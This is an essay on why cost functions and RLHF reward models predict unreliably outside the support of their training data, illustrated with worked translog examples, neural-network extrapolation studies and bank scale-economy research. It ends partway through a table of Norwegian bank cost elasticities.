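# Extrapolating flexible cost and reward functions beyond their training data

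## What it means to predict outside the data

Extrapolation is an old problem in statistics. It means using a fitted formula to predict outcomes for inputs unlike any in the data used to fit it.

A regulator ruling on a merger or the breakup of a monopoly may have cost records for a hundred firms and need to know what production would cost in a firm many times larger than any of them. A company that trains a language model faces a similar problem. It fits a second model, the reward model, to human judgments of the language model's answers, then trains the language model to score well on it. With enough training, the language model writes answers unlike those the judges saw. In both cases, the fitted formula returns a number for any input, and the number alone doesn't show whether there were any data near that input.

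### Cost functions and reward models

A cost function gives a firm's lowest possible cost of producing given outputs at given prices for inputs such as labor and capital. Average cost is that cost divided by output. A firm has scale economies where its average cost falls as output rises, and diseconomies where average cost rises. Much policy depends on which of the two holds at firm sizes no one has observed, because under scale economies one large firm can serve a market more cheaply than several small ones.

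The Cobb–Douglas, the simplest cost function in common use, makes the logarithm of cost a linear function of the logarithms of output and input prices. This forces the same degree of scale economies on firms of every size. To avoid such restrictions, economists in the 1970s turned to flexible functional forms, which have enough free parameters to match the value, slopes and curvature of any smooth function at one point. Gallant (1981), in *On the Bias in Flexible Functional Forms and an Essentially Unbiased Form*, gives this as the standard definition. The best known of these forms is the translog, in which log cost is a quadratic function of log outputs and log prices. Chalfant (1984), in *Selecting Functional Forms for Cost Functions*, notes that a form is flexible in this sense if it has enough parameters to let every second derivative take its own value. With one output and the four farm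 inputs he considers (capital, intermediate inputs, labor and land), a full quadratic in logs has 21 coefficients before theory imposes relationships among them.

The definition of "flexible" concerns only approximation at a single point. Taylor's theorem, the usual justification, holds only on what Gallant calls "a neighborhood of unspecified size". Chalfant, following the econometrician William Barnett, adds that this neighborhood may not include all of the data, let alone anything beyond them. Regression need not produce even the approximation at a point. Gallant explains that it finds the parameters that minimize an average error, in which each input is weighted by how often it occurs, so an input that never occurs has no weight.

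A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. Developers often build one by removing the final output layer of a trained language model and adding a layer that returns a single number, according to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They then fit the scores to comparisons. In the survey's running example, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source; the person prefers the second answer. The usual statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between the two scores:

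P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer leads by 1 and 88% if it leads by 2. Training minimizes the average of −ln sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) over the recorded pairs, where a is the answer the judge preferred and b is the other. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged because it depends only on differences, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

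### On and off the support

The support is the set of inputs that the process generating the training data can produce, which in practice means the region the data cover. Manski (1992) defines it precisely in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*. An input x₀ is on the support if there is a positive probability of observing inputs arbitrarily close to it, and off the support if some neighborhood of x₀ has probability zero. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define interpolation as inference on the support and extrapolation as inference off it. Because real samples are finite, a region on the support may contain only two of a thousand observed cases. That is little better than having none, so it makes sense to count prediction there as extrapolation too.

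Machine-learning researchers often define extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains every data point. For one variable, the hull is the interval from the smallest observation to the largest. For two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull is easier to picture than the support, but the two can differ greatly.

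Suppose every dairy in a sample makes only milk or only cheese. On a chart with milk on one axis and cheese on the other, all the data lie along the axes. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) analyzes this arrangement for any number of variables, where the data cover the range of each variable and the task is to predict for combinations of them. A dairy that makes a little of both products falls inside the convex hull, the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the data. A dairy that makes as much milk as the largest milk producer and as much cheese as the largest cheese producer falls outside it. Both dairies are outside the support of the data, but checking the range of each product separately would not reveal this.

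In high dimensions the hull has the opposite problem, because it excludes nearly every new point. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiment that once a data set has more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason, which is that almost all of the volume lies near the boundary. (If the sides of a 100-dimensional cube shrink by a tenth, the smaller cube holds about 0.003% of the original volume.) According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), checking the hull becomes useless when there are more dimensions than observations. Reward models work well above 100 dimensions. In the language model LLaMA 7B, for example, a reward layer would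 compute its score from 4,096 features, by the count of Liu and colleagues.

Yet models predict well on many of these "outside" points. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied to the 2021 paper by examining the last hidden layer of typical networks, the internal representation just before the output. Most test points did lie inside the hull there, and closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. Part of the dispute is over what counts as "outside". Fresh draws from the source of the training data are on the support by definition, whether or not they fall inside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues themselves think their result challenges the use of the hull definition as a guide to performance. The support is the better boundary, although it can't be observed directly.

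### A change in the inputs and a change in the relation

A prediction can also fail on familiar inputs because the relation between input and outcome has changed. If a new technology halves costs at every firm size, last year's cost curve is wrong even for the firms in the sample. If judges stop liking flattery, their old comparisons are misleading even for ordinary answers. In covariate shift, by contrast, the inputs change between training and use while the relation stays the same. For example, a firm may be bigger but use the same technology, or the answers may be stranger but the judges' standards unchanged.

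The ordinary conditional distribution of an outcome given an input is defined only for inputs that occur. Pfister and Bühlmann therefore use a fixed rule (a Markov kernel) that assigns a distribution of outcomes to every possible input, including those the data source never produces. Under covariate shift, the rule stays the same and only the distribution of inputs changes. They point out that most research on adapting models to new populations assumes that the old and new inputs have overlapping supports. A statistician can then give extra weight to the few old cases that resemble the new ones. This fails without overlap because there are no such cases, as when a drug trial that enrolled only adults is used to predict effects in infants.

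Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities*, distinguish extrapolation from predicting the effects of an intervention. Hotels raise their prices in peak season, so high prices go with full hotels, and a model fitted to those records can predict occupancy from posted prices. But the model can't be used to predict how a luxury tax would affect occupancy, even if every price involved is well inside the data. Mergers raise the same problem. If good management makes firms both large and cheap to run, merging two badly managed firms may not lower anyone's costs. Extrapolation is hard even when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same and only the input is new.

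### Why the data leave the answer open

Fitting a model means choosing a function f, from some class of candidates, that minimizes the average loss over the observations:

(1/n) × Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

If a function g equals zero everywhere on the support, then f + g gives the same prediction as the fitted f for every observation, and so has exactly the same loss. Off the support, g can take any value. Aboutaleb and colleagues therefore conclude that predictions there are arbitrary unless the class of candidate functions is restricted. The same argument applies to reward models, because their loss also depends only on scores at recorded answers.

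More data of the same sort would not help with extrapolation. Manski points out that even data on the whole population would not be enough, because changing the distribution of y at an input outside the support leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes unchanged. He therefore separates statistical problems, which ease as the sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain with a sample of unlimited size, and extrapolation is primarily an identification problem.

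Testing on held-out data, the standard safeguard against a bad fit, does not help either. The analyst fits the model on a random part of the sample and measures its error on the rest. This catches a model that has fitted the noise. But the held-out cases come from the same source and so have the same support, which means f and f + g have the same error on them as well. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good behavior once training against the reward has changed the distribution of answers.

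Manski finds that assuming smoothness does little to rule out alternatives like f + g, even if real cost curves are smooth and do not jump just past the last observation. Continuity implies that the outcome at x₀ is near the outcome at the closest supported point x₁ when x₀ is near x₁, but it does not specify how near is near enough. A firm 20 times the size of the largest in the sample may be close enough or much too far away. A smooth g can also rise as gradually as one likes and still reach any value far enough from the data.

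Extrapolation relies on an assumption that relates a function's values at distant inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the usual assumptions into three groups. Parametric assumptions fix a formula for the whole range, such as a straight line. Functional constraints impose a general property everywhere, for instance that the curve never falls or that it repeats. Mechanistic assumptions use a known process, such as a physical law. Every fitted model relies on such an assumption, even if it is unstated, and different kinds of model extend the same curve in quite different ways.

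Theory can supply the restriction, which Aboutaleb and colleagues regard as its main role in extrapolation. They compare a quadratic demand curve, which fits the observed data more closely, with a straight line that slopes down, as the theory that people buy less at higher prices predicts. They favor the line outside the range of observed prices. The theory rules out a quadratic that turns upward at high prices, but it allows many downward-sloping curves besides a straight line, so part of the extrapolation still rests on convenience.

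Reward models have the same gap. In the simplest version, r is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between paired answers. Liu and colleagues note that the comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that affect differences in reward. If the two answers in every training pair had the same length, changing the weight on length would not change the loss. The starting values and the fitting procedure would then determine that weight, rather than human judgment. When the model compared a long answer with a short one, part of the difference in their scores would be arbitrary.

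A test can reveal a wrong assumption about the region the data cover, but Manski calls failure outside that region "inherently not detectable". In his account, one can choose between models that fit the data equally well only by judging how plausible they are or by collecting new data at inputs where their predictions differ.

### Two cost curves

A small example puts numbers on this. Let x be the natural log of a firm's output, measured from the sample mean, and suppose the firms are spread evenly from x = −1 to x = 1, so that the largest is about seven times the size of the smallest. Input prices are the same for all of them. Consider two candidates for average cost, AC, measured relative to the firm at x = 0:

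- Curve A: ln AC = −0.10x
- Curve B: ln AC = −0.10x + 0.02x²

Curve A is the Cobb–Douglas case and curve B is the translog case. Theory requires total cost to rise with output. Both curves meet this requirement at every size of interest here, so it does not help to choose between them.

| x | Output relative to the largest observed firm | Average cost, A | Average cost, B | B above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
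| −1 | 0.14 | 111 | 113 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.37 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 92 | 2% |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 78 | 88 | 13% |
| 4 | 20 | 67 | 92 | 38% |

Inside the data, the curves never differ by more than 2%. At x = 4, a firm about 20 times the size of the largest observed, average cost is 38% higher on B than on A. The curves also have different policy implications. On A, the firm's average cost is 26% lower than that of the largest observed firm. On B, economies of scale end at x = 2.5 and average cost then rises, so by x = 4 it is back to the level of the largest observed firm.

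If each firm's average cost scatters around the true curve with a standard deviation of 10%, a sample of 100 firms is too small to show reliably which curve is right. The standard error of the estimated coefficient on x² is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the square root of the sample size times the variance of x². Here that is 0.10/√(100 × 0.089), or about 0.034. The coefficient that separates B from A is 0.02, well under one standard error. With roughly 1,100 firms, it would be two standard errors. Testing the curves on held-out firms would not help either, because if B is true, predicting with A raises the expected squared error on new firms from the same population by less than 1%.

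Now grant that the quadratic form is correct and only its coefficients are unknown. Within the sample the fit is tight, with a 95% interval for average cost of about 3% either way at the center and 6% at the edges. At x = 4 the interval spans a factor of about 2.8 either way. If the estimates happened to land exactly on B, it would run from a third of the average cost of the firm at x = 0 to 2.6 times that cost. (Leverage, a measure of how far an input lies from the bulk of the data, is what drives this widening.)

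An interval that wide at least looks like a warning, but ordinary practice can make it disappear. An analyst who finds the x² term statistically insignificant may well drop it and fit a straight line. The interval at x = 4 then shrinks from a factor of 2.8 to about 15% either way, even though the analyst has no new information. If B is the truth, the narrow interval will usually miss the true cost, since it centers on an average cost of about 67 and the true figure is 92.

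Even the wide interval covers only uncertainty about the coefficients, not about the form of the curve. Adding a term 0.01x³ to curve B changes no prediction inside the data by more than 1%, but it nearly doubles the prediction at x = 4. Adding 0.01x⁴ instead raises that prediction thirteenfold. With enough firms between −1 and 1, an analyst could eventually detect either term. But if the true curve follows B exactly up to x = 1.5 and then bends, say because a firm beyond that size needs another layer of management, the analyst could not detect the bend however many firms there were between −1 and 1. The quadratic's interval would still narrow toward zero width as the sample grew, even though its prediction could be badly wrong.

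Assumptions weaker than a fixed formula carry the same risk. Pfister and Bühlmann propose assuming that the slope of the curve, or some higher derivative, is no more extreme outside the data than inside. If B is the true curve, its slope inside the data runs from −0.14 to −0.06. Extending those slopes to x = 4 bounds average cost between 61 and 77, but the true value is 92 because B flattens and then turns upward outside the data. Applying the assumption to the second derivative instead makes both bounds equal the true value, because a quadratic's second derivative is constant, but we cannot tell from data between −1 and 1 which version to use.

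Including larger firms in the sample would help far more than adding firms of the same sizes. If the same 100 firms were spread over −2 to 2, the standard error on the x² coefficient would fall by a factor of four, which would otherwise take 1,600 firms in the original range. The coefficient of 0.02 would then be more than two standard errors from zero. A bend at x = 1.5 would fall inside the data, but a bend at x = 3 would still go undetected.

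## What different kinds of model predict beyond their data

Suppose curve A is true, so average cost falls by about 7% with each doubling of output. An analyst with data on the same 100 firms as before needs to predict the average cost of the giant firm at x = 4. The right answer is 0.67, with the average cost of the firm at x = 0 set to 1. Most standard methods would fit the curve closely within the data, but their predictions at x = 4 depend on how their formulas behave far from the data.

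### Predictions for the firm at x = 4

The figures below are idealized limits, calculated as if each method had recovered curve A perfectly within the range of the data. The exception is the row for the quadratic, which shows the effect of ordinary sampling error.

| Model | Behavior beyond the data | Average cost at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line or linear spline | Continues the last slope | 0.67 |
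| Random forest | Stays at the edge value | 0.90 |
| Kernel regression centered on the mean | Returns to the mean | 1.00 |
| Quadratic | Follows its squared term | 0.40 to 1.13 (one standard error either way) |
| Fourier terms alone | Repeat the curve from x = −1 | 1.11 |

A linear spline is a series of connected straight segments, the last of which continues indefinitely past the largest firm. Both the spline and a single straight line predict curve A correctly because it happens to be straight when output and average cost are in logs. With the 10% scatter of the earlier example, the standard error at x = 4 is about 7% for the line and 14% for a spline that can bend at x = 0, because the slope of the spline's last segment depends mainly on the larger half of the firms.

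In ordinary units, the same straight continuation would give absurd predictions. Average cost falls more and more slowly as output grows, but a line extended from the largest observed firm keeps falling at a constant rate. It reaches zero at about 11 times that firm's output, and at x = 4 it gives an average cost of −0.82. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on the decision to take logs.

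A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the range of output into intervals and predicts that a firm will have the average outcome of the sample firms in its interval. The last interval has no upper limit, so a firm at x = 4 gets the same prediction as the largest firms in the sample. Every prediction is an average of recorded outcomes, so a forest can't predict a cost below the lowest one recorded. Forests trained on people's valuations of gambles have the same limitation.

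Kernel regression predicts a firm's outcome from those of similar firms. One common version starts from the mean outcome and adds a contribution from each sample firm that shrinks with distance. If similarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the nearest firm to x = 4 has a similarity of e⁻¹⁸, or about one in 66 million. The contributions are then negligible, and the prediction is the mean, 1.00. An older version takes a weighted average of the outcomes, with weights that add up to one. The nearest firm gets nearly all the weight, however far away it is, and the prediction is 0.90. An analyst who reports only "kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel" could have used either version.

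The quadratic is the translog for a single output when input prices don't vary. In full, for a firm with output y that buys n inputs at prices p₁ to pₙ, the translog cost function is

ln C = a₀ + a₁ ln y + ½ a₂ (ln y)² + Σ bᵢ ln pᵢ + ½ Σ Σ bᵢⱼ ln pᵢ ln pⱼ + Σ gᵢ ln y ln pᵢ.

If curve A is true, the true coefficient on x² is zero, but an estimate from a sample of 100 firms will rarely be exactly zero. An estimate one standard error too high changes predictions inside the data by about 2% at most, but it raises the prediction at x = 4 to 1.13. An estimate one standard error too low reduces that prediction to 0.40. Beyond about x = 3, an error of that size in the squared term is larger than the true linear term.

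The Fourier flexible form, which Gallant proposed in 1981, adds waves to a formula of this kind. Its logarithmic version is a translog plus a trigonometric part, as Thompson explains in *Choice of Flexible Functional Forms*. With one output, the extra terms are

Σ [uⱼ cos(jz) + vⱼ sin(jz)], for j = 1, 2, …, J,

where z is log output rescaled to an angle. A wave returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so analysts usually scale the data to cover only 80% of one, which lets the two ends of the fitted curve differ. Here the data have a length of 2, so the waves repeat every 2.5. Whatever adjustment they make for the smallest firms, at x = −1, they make again at x = 1.5 and at x = 4. If the waves add 5% to the translog's prediction for the smallest firms, they also add 5% for a firm 20 times the size of the largest. Without a translog part, the whole prediction would repeat, and the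 giant firm would have the smallest firm's average cost of 1.11.

The Fourier terms are useful inside the data, which is why studies of bank costs often include them. Gallant (1982), in *Unbiased Determination of Production Technologies*, let the number of terms grow with the sample size and gave a bound on the approximation error. In large samples, a test for constant returns to scale then has the intended false-alarm rate, while a test based on the translog may not. Thompson calls the Fourier approximation global because it minimizes average bias across all the data points. This covers only the region with data, so it doesn't imply that the approximation is accurate for firms much larger than those in the sample.

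None of these methods is best in general. If curve B were true, the giant firm would have the same average cost as the largest observed firm, so the forest would be almost exactly right and the straight line badly wrong. The analyst can't reliably distinguish the two curves with data from 100 firms, and so can't use those data to decide which method to trust.

### Neural networks

A ReLU network is a standard kind of neural network. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. With one input, the network's output is a chain of straight segments. Fitted to the cost data, it would act like a linear spline and predict about 0.67.

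A ReLU network with many inputs similarly becomes linear along any straight path outward from the origin, because it has finitely many bends. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how soon this happens. They proved that in a two-layer network the slope along the path approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimal steps. They also trained ordinary networks of various widths and depths and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the data. The R² was always above 0.99, so the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as the path left the data.

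Those networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well only if the training data lay in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input never varied in training or when some inputs always had the same sign. Ordinary linear regression needs less varied data because it has a single slope for each input, whereas a network can have a different slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. The dairies that make only milk or only cheese pose the same problem, since no data lie in the direction of a dairy that makes both.

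Many current language models use smoother units, such as the GELU, so the ReLU result may not carry over to them. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on y = x² between −3 and 3 and tested them outside that range. A ReLU network with the correct slope at x = 3 continues along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of the true value of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

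The GELU network grew on both sides. A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes flat on the other, but some of the network's units grow to the right and others to the left. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, when the true value was 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 grew in both directions. Just outside the data, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the other two did, so a check at moderate distances would have made it look reliable.

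In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report what looks like the opposite, with models' predictions moving closer to a constant as inputs became less familiar. They trained image and text models and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, including blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by new users. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by how easily a simple classifier could learn to tell it apart from the training data. The constant was usually near the best prediction possible without seeing the input. Under squared error that is the average outcome, so a network behaving this way would predict 1.00 in the cost example.

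Their explanation has two parts. First, the trained weights respond mainly to a few directions among the network's internal features, and unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. Second, the remaining output comes from the network's constant terms, which alone produce something close to the best constant prediction. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason for the second part in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They show that networks learn the best constant early in training, before they learn to use the input, and they prove this for deep linear networks with constant terms.

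Kang and colleagues found exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant, and the altered images produced a stronger internal signal than the originals. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. The altered digits are the closer parallel to reward models under optimization, because optimization also searches for inputs that produce a particular output.

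The linear and constant predictions are compatible because the two groups tested different kinds of departure from the training data. In Xu's experiments the input grows, as when a firm produces more. Kang's images change in kind, but their pixel values stay in roughly the same range, and the accompanying theory covers only inputs within a fixed distance of the origin. Much of that theory concerns ReLU networks with no constant terms. Doubling every input to such a network exactly doubles its output, so the output changes linearly far along a straight path, as in Xu's result.

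Rocha and colleagues explain the difference by the type of network instead. They expect predictions to grow without limit in regression networks with few inputs and no normalization, a step that rescales internal values to a standard size. They expect predictions to drift toward a constant when there are many inputs, or when normalization or a probability output keeps values within bounds. Normalization can't be the whole explanation, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends with and without it. Rocha's measurements on the parabola come from networks with a single input, so the evidence for the effect of many inputs still comes from Kang's experiments.

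A network that predicts the costs of much larger firms would be expected to follow the linear pattern. A reward model's behavior is harder to predict. Normalization inside its underlying language model can keep its score from growing without limit, but a bounded score can still be much too high.

Even when predictions drift to a constant, that constant may not be safe. Kang and colleagues trained one model to predict the reward for each possible response to an image: 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten labels, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for declining, so the model declined more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never declined, because the correct response during training had always been a label.

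Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for correct extrapolation at any distance. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must rule out every other function it can represent. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers |x| and continues it correctly. It can also represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if trained on only three teeth, it will not produce the other 47. The cost curve that bends at x = 1.5 also fails the second condition. These conditions explain past successes and failures well, but an analyst with data only between −1 and 1 cannot check them.

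### Regular regions

Economists recognized the problem soon after they began using flexible forms. *A Survey of Functional Forms in the Economic Analysis of Production* (Fuss, McFadden and Mundlak, 1978) proposed two standards, which *The Need for Theoretically Consistent Efficiency Frontiers* (Sauer and Hockmann, 2005) summarizes. A form has interpolative robustness if it is well behaved within the range of the observations. It has extrapolative robustness if it also remains compatible with the assumptions of the analysis outside that range, as forecasting requires. *Functional forms in econometric model building* (Lau, 1986) used the related idea of an extrapolation domain, the set of inputs over which a form with given parameter values meets all the requirements of theory.

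For cost functions, economists call these requirements regularity conditions. Perroni and Rutherford (1996), in *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms*, list three that concern input prices. Cost can't be negative, it can't fall when an input price rises, and it must be concave in input prices. Concavity follows from the firm's freedom to substitute. If wages rise and the firm keeps buying the same inputs, its cost rises in a straight line with the wage. A firm that can replace some workers with machines may spend less, so its lowest possible cost can't rise above that line. Theory also requires cost to rise with output. The regular region is the set of input prices and output levels where an estimated cost function meets all these conditions.

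The translog can't be both flexible and regular everywhere. Labor's share of total cost is the slope of ln C with respect to the log wage, and the formula makes that share a linear function of log prices and log output. The share has to stay between 0 and 1, but a linear function with a nonzero slope eventually leaves that range. Suppose a firm has two inputs, labor and machines, and labor accounts for 30% of cost at average prices, with the share rising by 0.1 for each unit increase in the log of the relative wage. The share reaches zero when the relative wage falls to a twentieth of its average level, and concavity already fails at about 15% of that level. The analyst can prevent this only by setting the second-order coefficients to zero, which turns the translog into a Cobb–Douglas.

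In 1980, Caves and Christensen mapped the regular regions of the translog and another popular flexible form, the generalized Leontief. They studied consumer demand, where similar conditions apply, and showed that neither form necessarily satisfies those conditions over the full range of prices and incomes, as Chalfant and Gallant recount. According to Perroni and Rutherford, the translog was preferable when the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good or input with another as prices change, was near one, and the generalized Leontief was preferable when it was near zero.

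Barnett and Lee (1985), in *The Global Properties of the Minflex Laurent, Generalized Leontief, and Translog*, found that analysts using the generalized Leontief or translog can't know in advance where the regular region will lie, so they can't tell beforehand whether a prediction will fall inside it. The region's size, shape and location depend on parameters that the analyst has yet to estimate. They found points that stay regular whatever the parameters are only in a very small neighborhood of the one point where they had required regularity. The third form, the minflex Laurent, generally had larger regular regions, which expanded as real income rose. Barnett and Lee therefore recommended it for data with long-term growth, where they expected forecasts to fall inside the region.

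A forecast inside the regular region agrees with theory but may still be far from the truth, since curves A and B both satisfy the conditions at x = 4. An analyst can use the regular region of a Bell System cost estimate to reject some predictions, but not to validate the rest.

Flexibility alone does not make a model accurate far from its data. The term 0.01x³, which nearly doubled the prediction at x = 4 in the earlier example, has no effect on the value, slope or curvature at x = 0. Matching more derivatives does not always help. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth everywhere and equals 0.2 at x = 2. Its second-order Taylor approximation around zero, 1 − x², gives −3 there, the fourth-order gives 13, and the sixth-order gives −51. The errors grow because the series converges only between −1 and 1. Thompson notes that Taylor and Laurent expansions, the basis of many flexible forms, may be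 inaccurate for data outside their interval of convergence.

### Imposing curvature everywhere

One way to keep estimated functions from violating theory is to choose a form that always satisfies it. *Flexible Functional Forms and Global Curvature Conditions* (Diewert and Wales, 1987) reports that estimated flexible forms frequently fail the curvature conditions, and that methods for imposing curvature locally often give unsatisfactory results. The paper develops two ways to impose it at all prices. The first builds the cost function as a sum of concave functions with non-negative weights, which is always concave. The second generalizes a form due to McFadden in which imposing the right curvature at a single data point imposes it everywhere.

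A simple case with two inputs shows how the McFadden approach works. Let r be the wage divided by the price of machines, and write the cost of one unit of output, also divided by the price of machines, as

c = 0.5 + 0.6r − 0.1r².

The second derivative is −0.2 at every r, so the function is concave at all prices. Its slope, 0.6 − 0.2r, is the amount of labor the firm uses, which falls to zero at r = 3. Above that, the formula implies a negative amount of labor and a cost that falls as wages rise. Both are impossible, so the form can violate another regularity condition even though it is concave everywhere.

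Perroni and Rutherford measured how much this matters by setting up several three-input forms to match given elasticities at one central set of prices, then checking 325 combinations of prices. One was the normalized quadratic, a globally concave form that they attribute to Diewert and Wales. With equal cost shares and the largest elasticity of substitution set to 4, it was concave at all prices but met the full set of regularity conditions over only 31% of the price range, compared with 27% for the translog. With the largest elasticity set to 1, the normalized quadratic met the conditions over the whole range, and the translog met them over 61%.

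The elasticities also drifted. In that second case, the normalized quadratic kept them close to their starting values over only 9% of the price range, by one of Perroni and Rutherford's measures. The translog did so over 62%, and a form built by nesting functions with constant elasticities, which was regular everywhere, did so over 71%. This comparison favors forms whose elasticities change little, which is an advantage only if the real technology's elasticities also change little. Perroni and Rutherford acknowledge that the true technology is unknown away from the starting point, and that any choice of measure involves assumptions about it.

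Lau concluded in 1978 that no functional form should be expected to satisfy every reasonable criterion. By Sauer and Hockmann's account, he recommended limiting the domain where the form applies, while keeping flexibility and at least local consistency with theory. That is sensible advice for describing firms like those in the sample, but a regulator who has to judge a firm 20 times larger can't follow it, because that firm lies outside the domain.

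Global concavity wouldn't help that regulator much, because it restricts how cost responds to input prices but not how it responds to firm size. Attaching the same concave price terms to curves A and B would leave their predictions for the firm at x = 4 as far apart as before.

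## Bank cost curves and the largest banks

*Do Large Banks Have Lower Costs?* (Wheelock and Wilson, 2011) reports that the number of commercial banks in the United States fell from 14,482 in 1984 to 7,086 in 2008, while the average bank's assets grew fivefold after inflation. Bankers often justify mergers by economies of scale. If they are right, a merger can save resources and a legal cap on bank size can waste them. If average cost instead rises with size, mergers raise costs and a cap costs society little.

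After the 2008 financial crisis, caps on bank size became a serious proposal because the failure of a very large bank can endanger the whole financial system. *The Future of Large Internationally Active Banks* (2015) describes a tradeoff in which caps lower systemic risk but sacrifice economies of scale. It cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which JPMorgan Chase gained $6 billion to $7 billion in net income from synergies.

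The largest banks' costs matter most for this choice, but such banks are rare. According to Wheelock and Wilson's figures, the median U.S. commercial bank had assets of about $101 million in 2000 prices at the end of 2006. Three-quarters of banks had less than $231 million, while the largest had $994 billion, nearly 10,000 times the median. Jacewitz, Kravitz and Shoukry (2020), in *Economies of Scale in Community Banks*, report that about 97% of U.S. banks have less than $10 billion in assets. Small banks therefore largely determine the shape of a cost curve fitted to all banks.

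### A curve with one turning point

For decades most studies of bank costs used the translog cost function. At given input prices, its average cost curve is a parabola in logs, with only one turning point. If average cost falls among small banks and then begins to level off, the fitted parabola has to turn upward at some larger size, whether or not large banks have higher average costs.

Suppose every bank has the same fixed cost and spends the same amount on each extra dollar of loans. Average cost falls at every size, because a bigger bank spreads its fixed cost over more loans, but the savings shrink as banks grow. Let the fixed cost be a tenth of the other costs at a mid-sized bank, and let the sampled banks be evenly spaced on a log scale, from about a seventh of that bank's size to seven times its size. The best-fitting parabola stays within 4% of the true average cost throughout the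 sample, but it reaches its minimum at about 3.5 times the mid-sized bank's size and then rises. For a bank 20 times as large as the largest in the sample, it predicts an average cost nearly twice the true one.

Early studies using such curves found that banks exhausted their scale economies at $100 million to $200 million in assets. *Resolving the Scale Efficiency Puzzle in Banking* (McAllister and McManus, 1993) argued that faulty statistical methods had biased these results. It showed that the translog forces small and large banks onto one symmetric U-shaped curve, as *Estimation of Technical and Allocative Inefficiency Using Fourier Flexible Cost Frontiers* (Huang and Wang, 2003) recounts. With more flexible methods, McAllister and McManus found scale economies up to about $500 million in assets and roughly constant returns to scale above that.

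McAllister and McManus changed the functional form and also added financial capital, the bank's own funds, which earlier models had left out even though banks need it to lend. Their estimates therefore can't show how much of the old result came from the parabola alone.

Mitchell and Onvural (1996), in *Economies of Scale and Scope at Large Commercial Banks*, instead dropped small banks from the sample and fitted Fourier forms to 1986 and 1990 data on large banks. Their tests rejected the translog as biased, but they still found little evidence of scale economies. So fitting a more flexible curve doesn't always lead to the conclusion that large banks have scale economies.

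Wheelock and Wilson tested whether one translog fits banks of all sizes. They divided the banks in each quarter into groups with similar regulation and ownership, split each group at its median size, and fitted a separate translog to each half. If a single translog were correct, the two halves would have the same coefficients apart from sampling error. They rejected equality of the coefficients in all 374 comparisons. With samples this large, a test can detect differences too small to matter for policy, but the result does mean that small and large banks have different coefficients.

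### Predicting the effects of Norwegian mergers

*Scale economies, bank mergers, and electronic payments* (Humphrey and Vale, 2003) compared what different cost curves imply about actual mergers. The data were 1,572 annual observations of 131 Norwegian banks from 1987 to 1998. Only 34 of these, about three a year, came from banks with assets above 50 billion Norwegian kroner (NOK).

They fitted a translog, a Fourier form and a linear spline with seven segments. The main versions treat business and consumer loans as separate outputs and control for the spread of electronic payments, which cost banks a third to a half as much as paper ones. Two banks didn't report loans by type, which left 1,548 observations.

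The table below gives the elasticity of total cost with respect to loans, which is the percentage by which cost rises when lending grows by 1%. An elasticity below one means economies of scale, and above one, diseconomies.

| Bank assets, NOK billion | Observations | Translog | Fourier | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 255 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 458 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
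| 0.5 to 1 | 403 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 to 5 | 265 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
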